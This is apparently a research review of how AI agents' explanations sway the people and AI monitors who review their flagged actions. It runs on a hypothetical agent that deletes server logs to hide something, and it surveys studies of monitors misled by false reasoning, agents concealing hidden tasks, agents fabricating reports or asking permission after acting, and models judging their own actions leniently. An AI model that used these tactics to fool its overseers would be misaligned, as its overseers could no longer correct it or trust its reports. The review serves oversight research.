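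What people say about an explanation may therefore be a poor guide to how it affects their decisions. An organisation that wants to know whether agents' explanations sway its reviewers would learn more by comparing decisions made with and without the explanations than by asking reviewers how convincing they found them.

Some reviewers don't look at explanations at all. Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues, in *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations*, studied 11 security analysts at a large company who checked alerts from an AI system that classified files as malicious or benign. The researchers added a tool that showed which features of a file had most influenced its classification. Over 79 days, the system produced 2,834 alerts, and the analysts chose 17 of them for closer investigation. They opened an older explanation tool in two of the nine investigations before the new tool was added,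 and the new tool in two of the eight afterward.

The analysts agreed with the system in 15 of the 16 cases where it gave a definite answer, mostly without opening either tool. The new tool was in a separate program, and some analysts had missed the training session. Nyre-Yu and colleagues also concluded that working out why one of many detection systems had raised an alert was not an efficient way to judge the file. The analysts could look at the file itself and other data. A reviewer who has a disk reading might likewise have little need for the agent's explanation. Ignoring it would then be sensible, but much less so if the reviewer simply accepted the system's verdict instead.

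### False explanations that make sense

The explanations in these studies were mostly empty or irrelevant, whereas an agent that wanted to hide something would give a specific reason that supported its story. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations closer to that kind. In the study, 589 people rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, they saw feedback from an AI system and could revise their answer. About half of the feedback was wrong. One group saw only a verdict of true or false, while the other also saw an explanation written by GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI.

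| Effect on ratings, in points | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdict alone | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Further effect of a false explanation | +0.32 | −0.72 |

The explanations made the wrong verdicts over 40% more effective, but the verdicts alone accounted for about 70% of the total change. If reviewers responded to agents in the same way, an agent that called its deletion "routine" would achieve much of the persuasive effect before it mentioned the disk.

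False explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. Danry and colleagues had not registered this comparison in advance, and it doesn't prove that lies are more believable. People who already lean towards the right answer have little reason to change their rating when an honest explanation confirms it, but they have more room to change it when a false explanation contradicts it.

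People noticed some bad arguments. Their belief in false headlines rose by about 0.35 points less when the explanation did not logically support the verdict, although there was no reliable effect for true headlines. How far the false feedback moved people did not differ significantly with their scores on a test of reflection, which measures whether they question a tempting first answer. An earlier version of the study, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), reports that people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline's topic were slightly more inclined to believe a false headline after reading a false explanation.

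These results are hard to reconcile with the Eurovision study. People in both experiments gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, but they hardly changed it when judging songs and changed it a lot when judging headlines, possibly because they had heard part of each song but often had no independent way to judge a headline. Answering first is therefore not a dependable defence against being swayed by the AI. A reviewer who has seen the disk reading is in a better position than one who has only written down a hunch.

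GPT-3 is now far out of date, and newer models may be more persuasive. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) notes that conversations with language models have changed people's opinions on contested topics, sometimes making their beliefs more accurate. The participants in the headline study also had no reason to think that the AI was deceiving them. A reviewer looking at a flagged action does, and might be harder to persuade.

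### People who review agents' work

Two recent studies tested whether people checking the work of AI agents can find a problem behind an account that looks fine. Neither study involved agents with something to hide.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies, each with 12 people using an agent that browses the web. In the first, people gave the agent tasks and could follow its actions in a written log and in a live view of its browser. One person read in the log that the agent had added three items to a food order and believed it, although the browser showed only two. In another task, the agent had to work out what a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. For six users, it could not find a child's ticket price and estimated it instead. Only three of them noticed, and none of those three reached the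 correct answer.

In the second study, people judged whether the agent's finished answers were correct, using different summaries of its work. They recognized wrong answers as wrong 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% of the time with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary was used with different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. Some cited the supporting evidence they were shown, even though it did not establish the answer.

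The team then built an interface based on the list of requirements and assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but were hardly more accurate, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. A clearer account of an agent's work can therefore make reviewers feel better informed without making them much better at spotting problems. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who use software agents, cites similar warnings that people can misinterpret explanations and come to rely too much on AI.

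The other study, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), suggests that people may also stop checking once they see a sign that all is well. The researchers had 36 people each complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a fault that made the automatic tests fail, and in two it had a hidden fault that the tests missed. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

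Participants fixed the hidden fault in only 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked the code were more informative, averaging 4.1 when they caught the fault and 3.5 when they missed it. They also spent longer on the tasks where they caught it, at 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8. Skilled programmers did better than beginners, but people who often used agents did no better than people who rarely did.

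A visible failure may make people more careful for a short time. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden faults in tasks that came right after a task with failed tests, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, and some faults were much harder to find than others. The gap remained, though, after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for task difficulty.

### From favours to flagged actions

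None of these experiments asked people to decide whether an agent had misbehaved, so we can only infer what they imply about flagged actions. The copying machine experiment is an especially distant comparison. A person can let a stranger go first out of courtesy, without believing anything the stranger says, but a reviewer who clears a log deletion is supposed to have judged why it happened. The reviewer also has a flag as a warning to look carefully, while people at the copier had no such warning.

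Routine review still has much in common with the small favour. Most flags are false alarms, each case seems minor, and the reviewer may have seen hundreds like it. Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed AI users, who said they check work less when the stakes are low and after a system has done well for a while. Similarly, the testers who approved Claude Code's commands by hand caught fewer dangerous ones as the session went on.

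The incentives in review encourage carelessness more than those at the copying machine did. Agreeing to a large favour at the copier would have taken people time, and Langer and colleagues thought this effort made them listen. Accepting an explanation saves a reviewer time, while doubting it takes time. The harm from a wrong decision comes later and often falls on somebody else. So even when the action is serious, the reviewer may lack the immediate incentive that seemed to make people pay attention at the copier.

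The earlier log server example shows roughly how much this could matter. The server had 2,789 deletions, and in 220 of them the agent had something to hide. Suppose, purely for illustration, that reviewers cleared deletions as often as people at the copier agreed to let the stranger go first. At the rates for small favours, they would clear 132 of those 220 if the agents gave no reason and 205 if they gave an empty one. At the rates for large favours, they would clear 53 in either case.

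Experience might not solve the problem. In another of the 1978 experiments, Langer and colleagues mailed a pointless questionnaire to physicians and to people picked from the telephone directory. Physicians returned it 55% of the time when the covering letter had a familiar form, such as a polite request with a signature, and 32% when it did not. The other group showed no preference for the familiar form. Langer and colleagues suggested that physicians had received more letters like this and responded to the form out of habit. The evidence is weak, with about 20 people in each group, but reviewers who have read thousands of tidy summaries from agents could develop a similar habit.

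Paying attention also protects people better against empty reasons than against false ones. The experimenter's claim to be in a rush was scripted, and the experimenter went back to a table afterwards to count the other person's copies. Yet when the favour was large and people were supposedly paying attention, the claim seems to have raised agreement from 24% to 42%. A capable agent that deleted logs would say that the disk was full, and would seldom say only that the logs needed deleting. A monitor could not tell from careful reading alone whether the disk was full.

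## How AI monitors respond to the reasoning they read

Researchers can test how an agent's reasoning affects an AI monitor by showing the monitor an action, recording its verdict, and then showing it the same action with the reasoning. This would not work on a person, who would remember the first verdict. A model starts afresh each time, so if its verdict changes, the reasoning is probably the cause, though chance also plays a small part. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* reports that monitors' overall scores varied a little when they judged the same cases three times, but much less than scores varied between monitors.

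Reading an agent's reasoning can lead a monitor to correct a wrong verdict or abandon a right one. Suppose the agent on the log server deleted the logs to hide something. A monitor that saw only the command might clear it, then correctly flag it after reading that the agent wanted the record gone. Or it might flag the command at first, then wrongly clear it after reading that the disk was full.

### A small monitor that changed its mind

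Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, studied what happens when a model's instructions conflict with its training. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model from 2024, by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. One version earned high scores for complying with harmful requests, and others for always favouring one side of an ordinary choice, such as a small reward now over a larger one later, or a safe option over a gamble. In each of ten rounds, the model wrote 16 responses to every prompt, and the training pushed it towards the highest-scoring response and away from the lowest-scoring one.

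Howe and Carroll then gave each model new prompts, along with principles that required the opposite of what it had been trained to do. A model trained to take immediate rewards, for example, now had instructions to favour long-term value. The more training a model had received, the less it followed the principles and the more motivated its reasoning became. It reached the answer its training had rewarded by misreading the principles or playing down those that conflicted with that answer. This happened both in models trained to be cautious and in models trained to take risks.

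A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rated the reasoning from 1 for fully genuine to 5 for fully motivated. One of the researchers also rated 50 of the examples, and the two ratings differed by at most one point in 46 of them.

The monitor, an original copy of Llama 3 8B, judged whether each response followed the spirit of the principles, first from the final answer alone and then with the reasoning as well. Howe and Carroll counted the violations it caught from the answer alone but approved after reading the reasoning. This count rose during training in all five versions of the experiment.

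Part of that rise was bound to happen because the models broke the principles more often as training went on, so the monitor had more violations to misjudge. The count also leaves out any violations the monitor missed at first and caught after reading the reasoning. The experiment therefore shows that reasoning can turn a correct verdict into a wrong one, but not that this monitor did worse overall when it read the reasoning. Howe and Carroll ran each experiment only once, on about 60 test prompts.

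When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite replaced the original monitor, the reasoning misled it in no more than two of about 60 cases, no matter how long the other model had trained. That is reassuring, but companies often use small monitors because large ones are slow and expensive. An operator could have a small monitor pass doubtful cases to a larger one, but the small monitor would not pass on a case if the agent's argument had convinced it. The fast first filter in Claude Code avoids this problem because it never reads the agent's prose.

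The training was also harsher than a real developer's would be. Every example rewarded behaviour that the later instructions forbade, and Howe and Carroll find it hard to believe that a leading developer would train a model this way. In their main set-up, they also asked the model which answer it thought was right before it considered the principles, which encourages rationalisation. When they only told the model to follow the principles, it complied more often, but in most cases motivated reasoning still increased with training.

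### False claims that the record contradicts

In Howe and Carroll's experiment, the model that acted also wrote the reasoning, so the answers and the arguments changed together during training. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) changed only the reasoning. The study used records of 800 attempts by web agents at 659 tasks, such as booking a hotel or finding a product. Each record contained the agent's actions, its reasoning and screenshots of the pages it visited. Another AI model rewrote the reasoning, and nine AI models then judged whether the agent had completed its task.

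These judges assessed whether tasks had succeeded, not whether misconduct had occurred. Their main error was accepting a failed task as a success, a false positive in the study's terms. The equivalent error for a misconduct monitor would be judging a bad action acceptable.

Rewriting only the style of the reasoning, without adding new claims, typically raised the false positive rate by 5 to 10 percentage points. Adding false claims about what had happened raised it more, by 20 to 30 points for GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V, two of the most easily misled judges. In one case, the record of the agent's clicks showed that it had picked the wrong check-in date. The judge detected the mistake when given the original reasoning but accepted the rewritten account.

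The researchers also tried warning the judges to rely on the actions and screenshots and not to trust the agent's reasoning blindly.

| Judge | Failed tasks accepted with the original reasoning | Rise after false claims of progress | Rise when the judge had a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 6.4% | 7.5 points | 3 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15.6% | 7.5 points | 3 points |
| GPT-4o | 29.2% | 27 points | 18 points |

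The warning helped all three judges, but it barely helped Pixtral-12B, a smaller model: the rise in its false positives fell only from 36 points to 32. Letting judges think for longer, or taking a majority vote over as many as 32 verdicts, also reduced the effect without removing it. Misreading the images cannot fully explain the effect, because false claims still raised GPT-4o's false positives by 17.5 points when it read written descriptions of the screenshots.

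False claims in agents' reasoning make GPT-4o's approval weaker evidence of success. With the original reasoning, GPT-4o accepted 29.2% of failures and 91.6% of successes, a likelihood ratio of 0.32. If half of all tasks fail, a task it approves has a 24% chance of having failed. If the agents that failed make false claims while the others reason as before, the ratio rises to 0.62 and the chance of failure to 38%. Approval is still some evidence of success, but an operator who relied on GPT-4o's earlier record would trust it too much.

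Strong warnings, or hiding the reasoning altogether, also made judges reject more of the tasks that had succeeded, often 10 to 20 points more. *Gaming the Judge* concludes that such measures mostly make judges stricter and do little to help them tell real progress from invented progress. When o4-mini could not see the agents' unaltered reasoning, it recognised about 13 points fewer of the real successes. Without the reasoning, judges probably found it harder to tell what the agents' clicks were for.

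The judges were graded against imperfect answers. GPT-5 supplied the answers for 500 of the 800 records, and it agreed completely with a human on a sample of 50. GPT-5-mini was one of the judges, and its good results may partly reflect its similarity to GPT-5. The judges are also a generation or more behind the best models of late 2026. All of the rewritten reasoning came from a model told to mislead, so the study measures how far judges can be swayed but not how often agents sway them in ordinary work.

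### When reading the reasoning helps

An agent's reasoning can also reveal its misbehaviour. Korbak and colleagues note that when models exploit a flaw in their training or obey instructions planted on a web page, they often write openly that they are doing so. They cite a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues, among others, to argue that monitors can catch more misbehaviour by reading the reasoning than by watching actions alone.

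OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test of this idea, using a method that Guan and colleagues at OpenAI developed in 2025. One model does a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. The question might be whether a planted hint changed an answer, which steps led to a solution, or whether the model tried to cheat on a coding test. The monitor sees the chain of thought, the actions and outputs, or all three. Its score combines the share of real cases it catches with the share of innocent cases it clears, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero.

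Monitors that could read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions, as Guan and colleagues had found. Scores also generally rose with the length of the reasoning, which fits the earlier argument that a model has to write down what it cannot work out internally.

The advantage depends on what the model writes. Astra's reasoning was less revealing than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because it was shorter and sometimes almost empty. When OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of equal length, the gap largely closed in three of the tests but remained in two others. In one set of health questions, a hint shifted Astra's answers while its reasoning gave what looked like independent grounds for them. But the monitor learned more from Astra's actions and final answers than from Sol's, in some tests because Astra mentioned the hint in its answer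 more often.

More revealing reasoning can also cause false alarms. On coding tasks with no honest solution, the monitor wrongly flagged some of Sol's attempts because Sol tried a shortcut and then undid it, or wrote about tricks that looked suspicious. On the log server, an innocent agent might consider deleting the access records, decide against it and remove only old error messages. A monitor that reads its reasoning could flag it for the idea it rejected.

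*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) audits what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish and finds that all three report some form of comparison between monitors with and without access to a model's reasoning. The developers use different tasks, conditions and measures, so nobody can yet say whose models' reasoning helps monitors most.

### Admissions and excuses

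These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a chain of thought contains different kinds of statement. If the server agent writes that it wants the logs gone before anyone reads them, it reveals an intention that its command doesn't show. An agent that hopes to be cleared has no reason to invent that intention, so a monitor can give the statement a lot of weight. If the agent writes that the disk is full, it makes a factual claim that would help it even if it were false. Monitors therefore judge better with the reasoning when it contains an admission, and worse when they accept an excuse they could have checked.

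The balance also depends on how much the action reveals by itself. Let a be the share of bad actions that the monitor catches without the reasoning. Let r be the share of the missed ones that it catches after reading the reasoning, and m the share of the caught ones that the reasoning talks it out of. With the reasoning, it catches

a × (1 − m) + (1 − a) × r

This is more than a only if r/m is greater than a/(1 − a).

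In the earlier example, the agent had something to hide in 220 of the deletions. Suppose that reading the reasoning lets the monitor catch 50% of the cases it would otherwise miss (r) but makes it miss 10% of those it would otherwise catch (m). If the monitor catches 40% of the 220 from the commands alone, that is 88 cases. Reading the reasoning adds 66 and loses about 9, for a total of about 145. If it catches 90% from the commands alone, or 198 cases, reading the reasoning adds 11 and loses about 20, so the total falls to about 189. At these invented rates, reading the reasoning increases the number caught as long as the monitor catches fewer than about 83% of bad actions without it.

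The experiments roughly fit this pattern. Howe and Carroll counted only violations that the monitor already recognised from the answer, so adding the reasoning could only worsen its verdicts. In *Gaming the Judge*, the screenshots often showed that the task had failed. OpenAI points out that highly destructive actions are usually obvious without the reasoning, whereas a model that deliberately does badly on a test can look exactly like one that lacks the ability. The log deletion is more like the second case, because the command is the same whatever the motive. An admission in the reasoning is very useful to a monitor with no access to the disk and less useful to one that can see a disk reading. A monitor that has a reading should not let the agent's account override it.

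Davies and Bearman warn that an agent's biased reasoning can mislead a monitor even when the agent isn't trying to. They cite Anthropic's account of its 2026 hacking incidents, one of which a monitor missed. They recommend that developers compare monitors that see only actions, monitors that see only reasoning, and monitors that see both, and that at least one test scenario include biased reasoning. A developer that tested only on agents that confess would measure r but not m.

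### Does a stronger monitor solve the problem?

The contrast between Llama 3 8B and Gemini suggests that a better monitor would be enough. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) tested how well ten judges of varying strength could tell whether an answer was correct, with or without the reasoning behind it. The table shows how four of them judged Qwen3-8B's answers to 500 factual questions. Qwen3-8B is a small model, and only 23.2% of its answers were right.

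| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, without reasoning | Wrong answers accepted, with reasoning | Right answers rejected, without reasoning | Right answers rejected, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 16% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 11% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 9% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 9% | 44% |

The weak judge accepted almost everything once it had read the reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted far fewer wrong answers after reading it, but also began to reject 44% of the right ones. It had been 7.5 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one, and was now only 2.1 times as likely. Its rejections had become weaker evidence that an answer was wrong, though its approvals were stronger evidence that an answer was right. Its overall accuracy still rose from 76% to 84%, because most of the answers were wrong. Most of an agent's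 actions are harmless, so a monitor that flagged 44% of the harmless ones would raise too many false alarms to be useful.

How well a judge resists misleading reasoning also depends on which model wrote it. When the answers and reasoning came from DeepSeek-V3.1, a much more capable model than Qwen3-8B, every judge, including the strong ones, accepted more answers after reading the reasoning. Tu and colleagues suggest that this is because even its mistaken reasoning was plausible and well organised. A monitor that can detect a small agent's misleading explanations may therefore be fooled by an agent as capable as itself.

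Tu and colleagues also found that judges react to how smoothly the reasoning reads. When they inserted true but irrelevant facts at the start of Qwen3-8B's reasoning, GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 49% to 18%, and DeepSeek-V3.1's fell from 24% to 1%. An honest agent that rambles could attract suspicion in the same way. However, the judges had to answer without reasoning first, which might have made them more sensitive to style.

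A judge's accuracy on standard tests is a poor guide to how easily reasoning sways it. In *Gaming the Judge*, GPT-4o and o4-mini scored almost the same on a standard measure of accuracy, but false claims of progress raised GPT-4o's false positives by 27 points and o4-mini's by 7.5. The judges that best resisted these claims were good at reasoning about what the screenshots showed. For a monitor on the log server, the comparable skill would be checking the agent's explanation against the server's output, which a general test of intelligence might not measure.

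No monitor can find what the reasoning leaves out. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes models that learned to exploit badly designed rewards, and did so in at least 59% of attempts at coding tasks and at least 93% of attempts at two other kinds of task. GPT-5.6 Luna, a recent OpenAI model, monitored their reasoning and averaged only 0.13 and 0.17 on two measures of detection where a perfect score is 1. It beat GPT-4.1-mini, a much older and weaker monitor, by only about 0.1. In the formula, a stronger monitor can reduce m by resisting bad arguments, but it can raise r only if the agent's reasoning contains something to find.

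### Models that judge their own work

Companies sometimes have a model check its own actions, for instance by asking a coding agent to review the change it has just made. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested ten models on this. Each model rated the risk or correctness of an action either in the conversation where it had just taken the action, or in a new conversation where a user supplied the same action for review.

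Models judged their own work more leniently in the conversation where they produced it than in a new one, especially when the work was bad. GPT-5 rated a working solution above a broken one 99% of the time when it judged its own code in a new conversation, 92% when it did so one turn after writing it, and 89% when it did so in the same response. In another test, a model was five times as likely to approve code that followed a planted instruction when it judged the code in the original conversation. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the riskiness of leaking a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 after leaking it itself. Models also sometimes rated their work more harshly in the original conversation, but this was five to ten times less common.

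This leniency was strongest when the model had just taken the action itself, and weak or absent when the researchers placed another author's work in its side of the conversation. Telling a model that it had written the code did not produce the leniency. Giving the model more room to reason did not reliably reduce the leniency. A new conversation is therefore better for a review than the old one, even if the reviewer is the same model.

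Tu and colleagues compared self-review with review by an outside judge that had read the same reasoning, and found almost no difference. Qwen3-8B accepted 61.4% of its own answers immediately after writing them. As a separate judge, it accepted 61.7% when it could read the reasoning and 53.7% when it could not. For these factual questions, reading the reasoning seems enough to explain the leniency, without assuming that the model favors its own work. Khullar and colleagues studied actions such as leaking documents and writing unsafe code, where a model's commitment to what it has already done may matter more.

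Developers can easily miss this leniency because they usually test monitors on a fixed collection of actions, most of which the monitor did not take. A model could do well on such a collection and still judge its own actions leniently in use, so Khullar and colleagues warn that developers may set its flagging threshold wrongly. If the agent on the log server also served as its own monitor, accurate judgments of other agents' deletions would be weak evidence that it would flag its own.

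## Asking the system to account for itself afterwards

Besides judging its own work, an agent can help a monitor by answering questions about what it did. On the log server, a monitor could ask what the agent knew about the disk, why it chose the logs and what else it considered deleting. The agent might say that a disk alarm went off at 14:05, which somebody can look up. It might say that it never opened the logs, although its commands show that it searched them an hour earlier. Or it might admit that it wanted to remove the record of its own mistake.

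Sometimes a direct question is enough to get a system to disclose what it did. *The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) cites a staged test in which a leading model secretly replaced part of a training run's data with zeros and reported no errors. The model disclosed the change only when questioned directly.

But answers generally help less than one might hope. In *Interactive Monitoring*, Shan, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave five AI agents routine tasks, such as sending emails or making payments. Some runs also included a hidden side task that went against the user's interests. A monitor could question the agents as they worked. Two other AI models then scored how suspicious each run looked, first from the record up to the first question, then with the question added, and then with the answer added too. Adding the question made the scores more accurate, perhaps because it showed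 which behaviour had worried the monitor. Adding the answer did not consistently improve them further. However, the scoring models did not check the claims in the answers.

Questioning an agent in the middle of a task also changes what it does next. Agents completed the hidden task in 46.0% of runs when they only expected questions, and in 20.7% when the monitor questioned them intensively. A monitor that has asked questions should therefore treat a clean finish as weaker evidence of innocence. If innocent agents never take the harmful action, finding that an agent hasn't taken it multiplies the odds of a hidden task by 0.54 when the agent only expected questions, and by 0.79 when it was questioned intensively.

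### What an admission and a denial are worth

Let q be the share of guilty agents that admit their misbehaviour when asked, and p the share of innocent agents that falsely admit to it. The likelihood ratios are

admission: q / p

denial: (1 − q) / (1 − p)

An innocent agent rarely has a reason to confess, so p is usually small. An admission can therefore be strong evidence of guilt even if few guilty agents make one. A denial is strong evidence of innocence only if nearly every guilty agent would have confessed. The table starts from the 7.9% suspicion after the log deletion and assumes that 1% of innocent agents would falsely admit to hiding something.

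| Guilty agents that admit it | Suspicion after an admission | Suspicion after a denial |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 20% | 7.7% |
| 30% | 72% | 5.7% |
| 60% | 84% | 3.3% |
| 97% | 89% | 0.3% |

The admission has to concern the motive. An agent that says "yes, I deleted the logs" has only confirmed what the record already shows.

The value of an admission also depends heavily on p. If 10% of innocent agents would falsely confess, an admission in the 30% row raises suspicion only to 20%. Language models can be agreeable enough to make false confessions a concern. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had models choose the better of two texts and then pressed them to change their minds. The median of the 13 models gave in 91.4% of the time. Giving up a preference is different from confessing to misconduct, but a monitor that keeps accusing an agent may also get an admission that is only agreement.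 An admission is more reliable evidence if it includes a fact that the monitor did not supply and can check, such as which log entry the agent wanted to delete.

### How often misbehaving models admit it

Early results were discouraging. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported in December 2024 that OpenAI's o1 mostly kept denying harmful actions, such as disabling oversight, when asked follow-up questions. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) cites that result and reports a similar one for GPT-4.1, which never revealed an objective under questioning when it had been instructed to keep it secret. Claude Sonnet 4 disclosed more, up to 40% of the details.

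Later models differ too much for a single rate to describe them. In the tests by Shan and colleagues, 28–31% of the agents' first answers disclosed the hidden task. That fell to 2–4% when the agents had instructions to conceal it, and to 3–9% when they had permission to deceive. With that permission, 27–30% of the checkable answers contained a fabrication. A denial from an agent with a strong reason to conceal is therefore weak evidence, about as weak as the top row of the table suggests.

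Fayyazi and colleagues studied reports by four open-weight models that had recognised an action as unauthorised and taken it anyway. The share of false reports was 5% for Gemma-4, 7% for gpt-oss, 46% for Qwen3.8 and 71% for Muse-Glimmer. Some of the other reports left the action out instead of admitting it. Being recent or capable does not guarantee an accurate account either. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 was one of the two models most often wrong about the situation when investigators questioned eleven about its July 2026 security incident.

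Before some false reports, an agent acted without permission and then asked for permission as if it had not yet acted. When somebody refused, it reported that it had been unable to go ahead. Across 1,081 violations, 70% of reports were false after such a late request, compared with 8% otherwise. A monitor can spot late requests by comparing the time of each request with the server's record of the action. Late requests are little help in judging Muse-Glimmer's reports, about 70% of which were false whether or not it had made one.

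### Sincere but wrong accounts

An agent can also give a false account without lying, as people often do. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) describes patients with certain brain lesions who give fluent, false explanations of their own behaviour and believe them. Psychologists call this confabulation, and healthy people do it too. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. As Wu recounts, people preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. They never mentioned position and justified their choices with differences that did not exist.

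Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues later asked people to choose between photographs of two faces, then secretly handed them the one they had rejected. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many gave detailed reasons for a choice they hadn't made. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) gives a higher figure of at most 26%. When Wu repeated the experiment with 50 people comparing pairs of AI responses, they missed 91% of the swaps.

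Wu also tested 15 language models by calmly telling them that they had preferred the response they had rejected. Nine accepted this no more than 1.5% of the time, while the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time. The models could reread their first answer, which included their reasons. When that answer contained only the choice, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, though six models still almost always caught the error. An agent that deleted logs without comment similarly has little to reread when asked why it did so.

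This kind of error is easy because a language model computes each new word from all the text so far, including the question it is answering. Shkolnikov (2026) points out in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* that the model's stated reason may therefore have formed only after the question arrived, when the action to be explained was already in the text.

An honest mistake can therefore make an innocent agent look like a liar, or lead a guilty agent to deny a motive it cannot report.

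Ignorance does not explain every false account, though. Fayyazi and colleagues found that, among the agents that asked for permission too late, seeing the true log of their actions before reporting reduced false reports only from 80% to 71%.

A reliable lie detector would help to separate lies from errors, but current ones fail where they matter most, on models trained to deceive. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested detectors on models instructed to lie and on 13 models they had trained to hide something the models demonstrably knew. Three detectors that used the models' activations or answer probabilities had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85 on instructed lies but only 0.50 to 0.65 on trained ones (guessing scores 0.5). An AI judge that read the chain of thought scored 0.82 on the trained models, partly because the researchers had chosen models that wrote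 their hidden beliefs there.

### Whether a model can observe its own workings

A model's answer about its motives would be more valuable if the model could observe something nobody else can. Philosophers call this privileged access. For example, a person knows they are hungry without watching their own behaviour, while everyone else has to infer it.

A model's apparent success at reporting on itself can have a simpler explanation. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of a model that correctly reported its sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are. Later work found that the model relied on cues in the text that any reader could use, rather than reading its own settings.

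Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) designed a stricter test in *Looking Inward*. They trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model to predict the first from records of its behaviour. The first model still predicted itself better than the second model did, which suggests that it had information the records lacked. But they had no success on more complex tasks, and explaining a long session on a server is much more complex than the tasks they used.

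In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded the pattern of activations associated with a concept, such as text in capital letters. He then added this pattern to the activations of Anthropic's Claude models while asking whether they noticed an unusual thought. When the pattern was added at the right strength and place, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time.

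Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to questioning an agent about its actions. He inserted the word "bread" into a conversation as though the model had written it. When asked about the word, the model called it an accident. When he also added the activation pattern for bread at an earlier point, the model said it had written the word intentionally. It was apparently consulting its earlier state as well as the text, but this led it to claim it had intended a word it never wrote.

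Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that such results show introspection in a strong sense. They added a condition that pushed a model towards a concept through the prompt alone, without altering its activations. Four open-weight models often reported this as tampering too, so they may have detected only that something was unusual. By contrast, *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) changed models' hidden states while keeping the visible text the same, and identified internal components that influence whether a model reports a change and where it locates that change. The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence for privileged access mixed.

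Even if models have this kind of access, it seems to contribute little to what they say about their conduct. Blandfort and Pawar (*Strangers to Themselves*, 2026) asked models how often they would do things like abandon a correct answer under pressure, then compared the answers with what the models did. The correlation was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions. But the same models' answers about "capable AI agents in general" correlated more closely with their behavior, at 0.28, as did other models' answers about themselves, at 0.35. Leading models were no better than smaller ones at identifying their own tendencies. These were forecasts, whereas an agent explaining a past deletion can consult its record. Still, the results suggest that an agent asked about its motives may describe what a typical AI system would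 have been doing.

### Training models to report on themselves

Developers can try to raise q by training models to admit what they know. Manas Joglekar and colleagues developed OpenAI's method, in which the model writes a confession after its main answer. The model lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) explains that a separate scoring model rewards the confession only for honesty, and that nothing in the confession affects the reward for the main answer. Willison (2026) quotes the researchers comparing this to an anonymous tip line where a model can turn itself in and still keep what it gained by misbehaving.

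OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the probability that the model broke its instructions and did not confess was 4.4%. The share of violations it failed to confess depends on how often it broke its instructions. That share would be 8.8% if it did so in half of the tests and 44% if it did so in a tenth of them. Most failures to confess came from genuine confusion, such as when instructions were ambiguous or the model had not noticed a mistake. In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak scoring model that the trained model could fool. The trained model learned to cheat in its main answers, but its confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly all of its violations.

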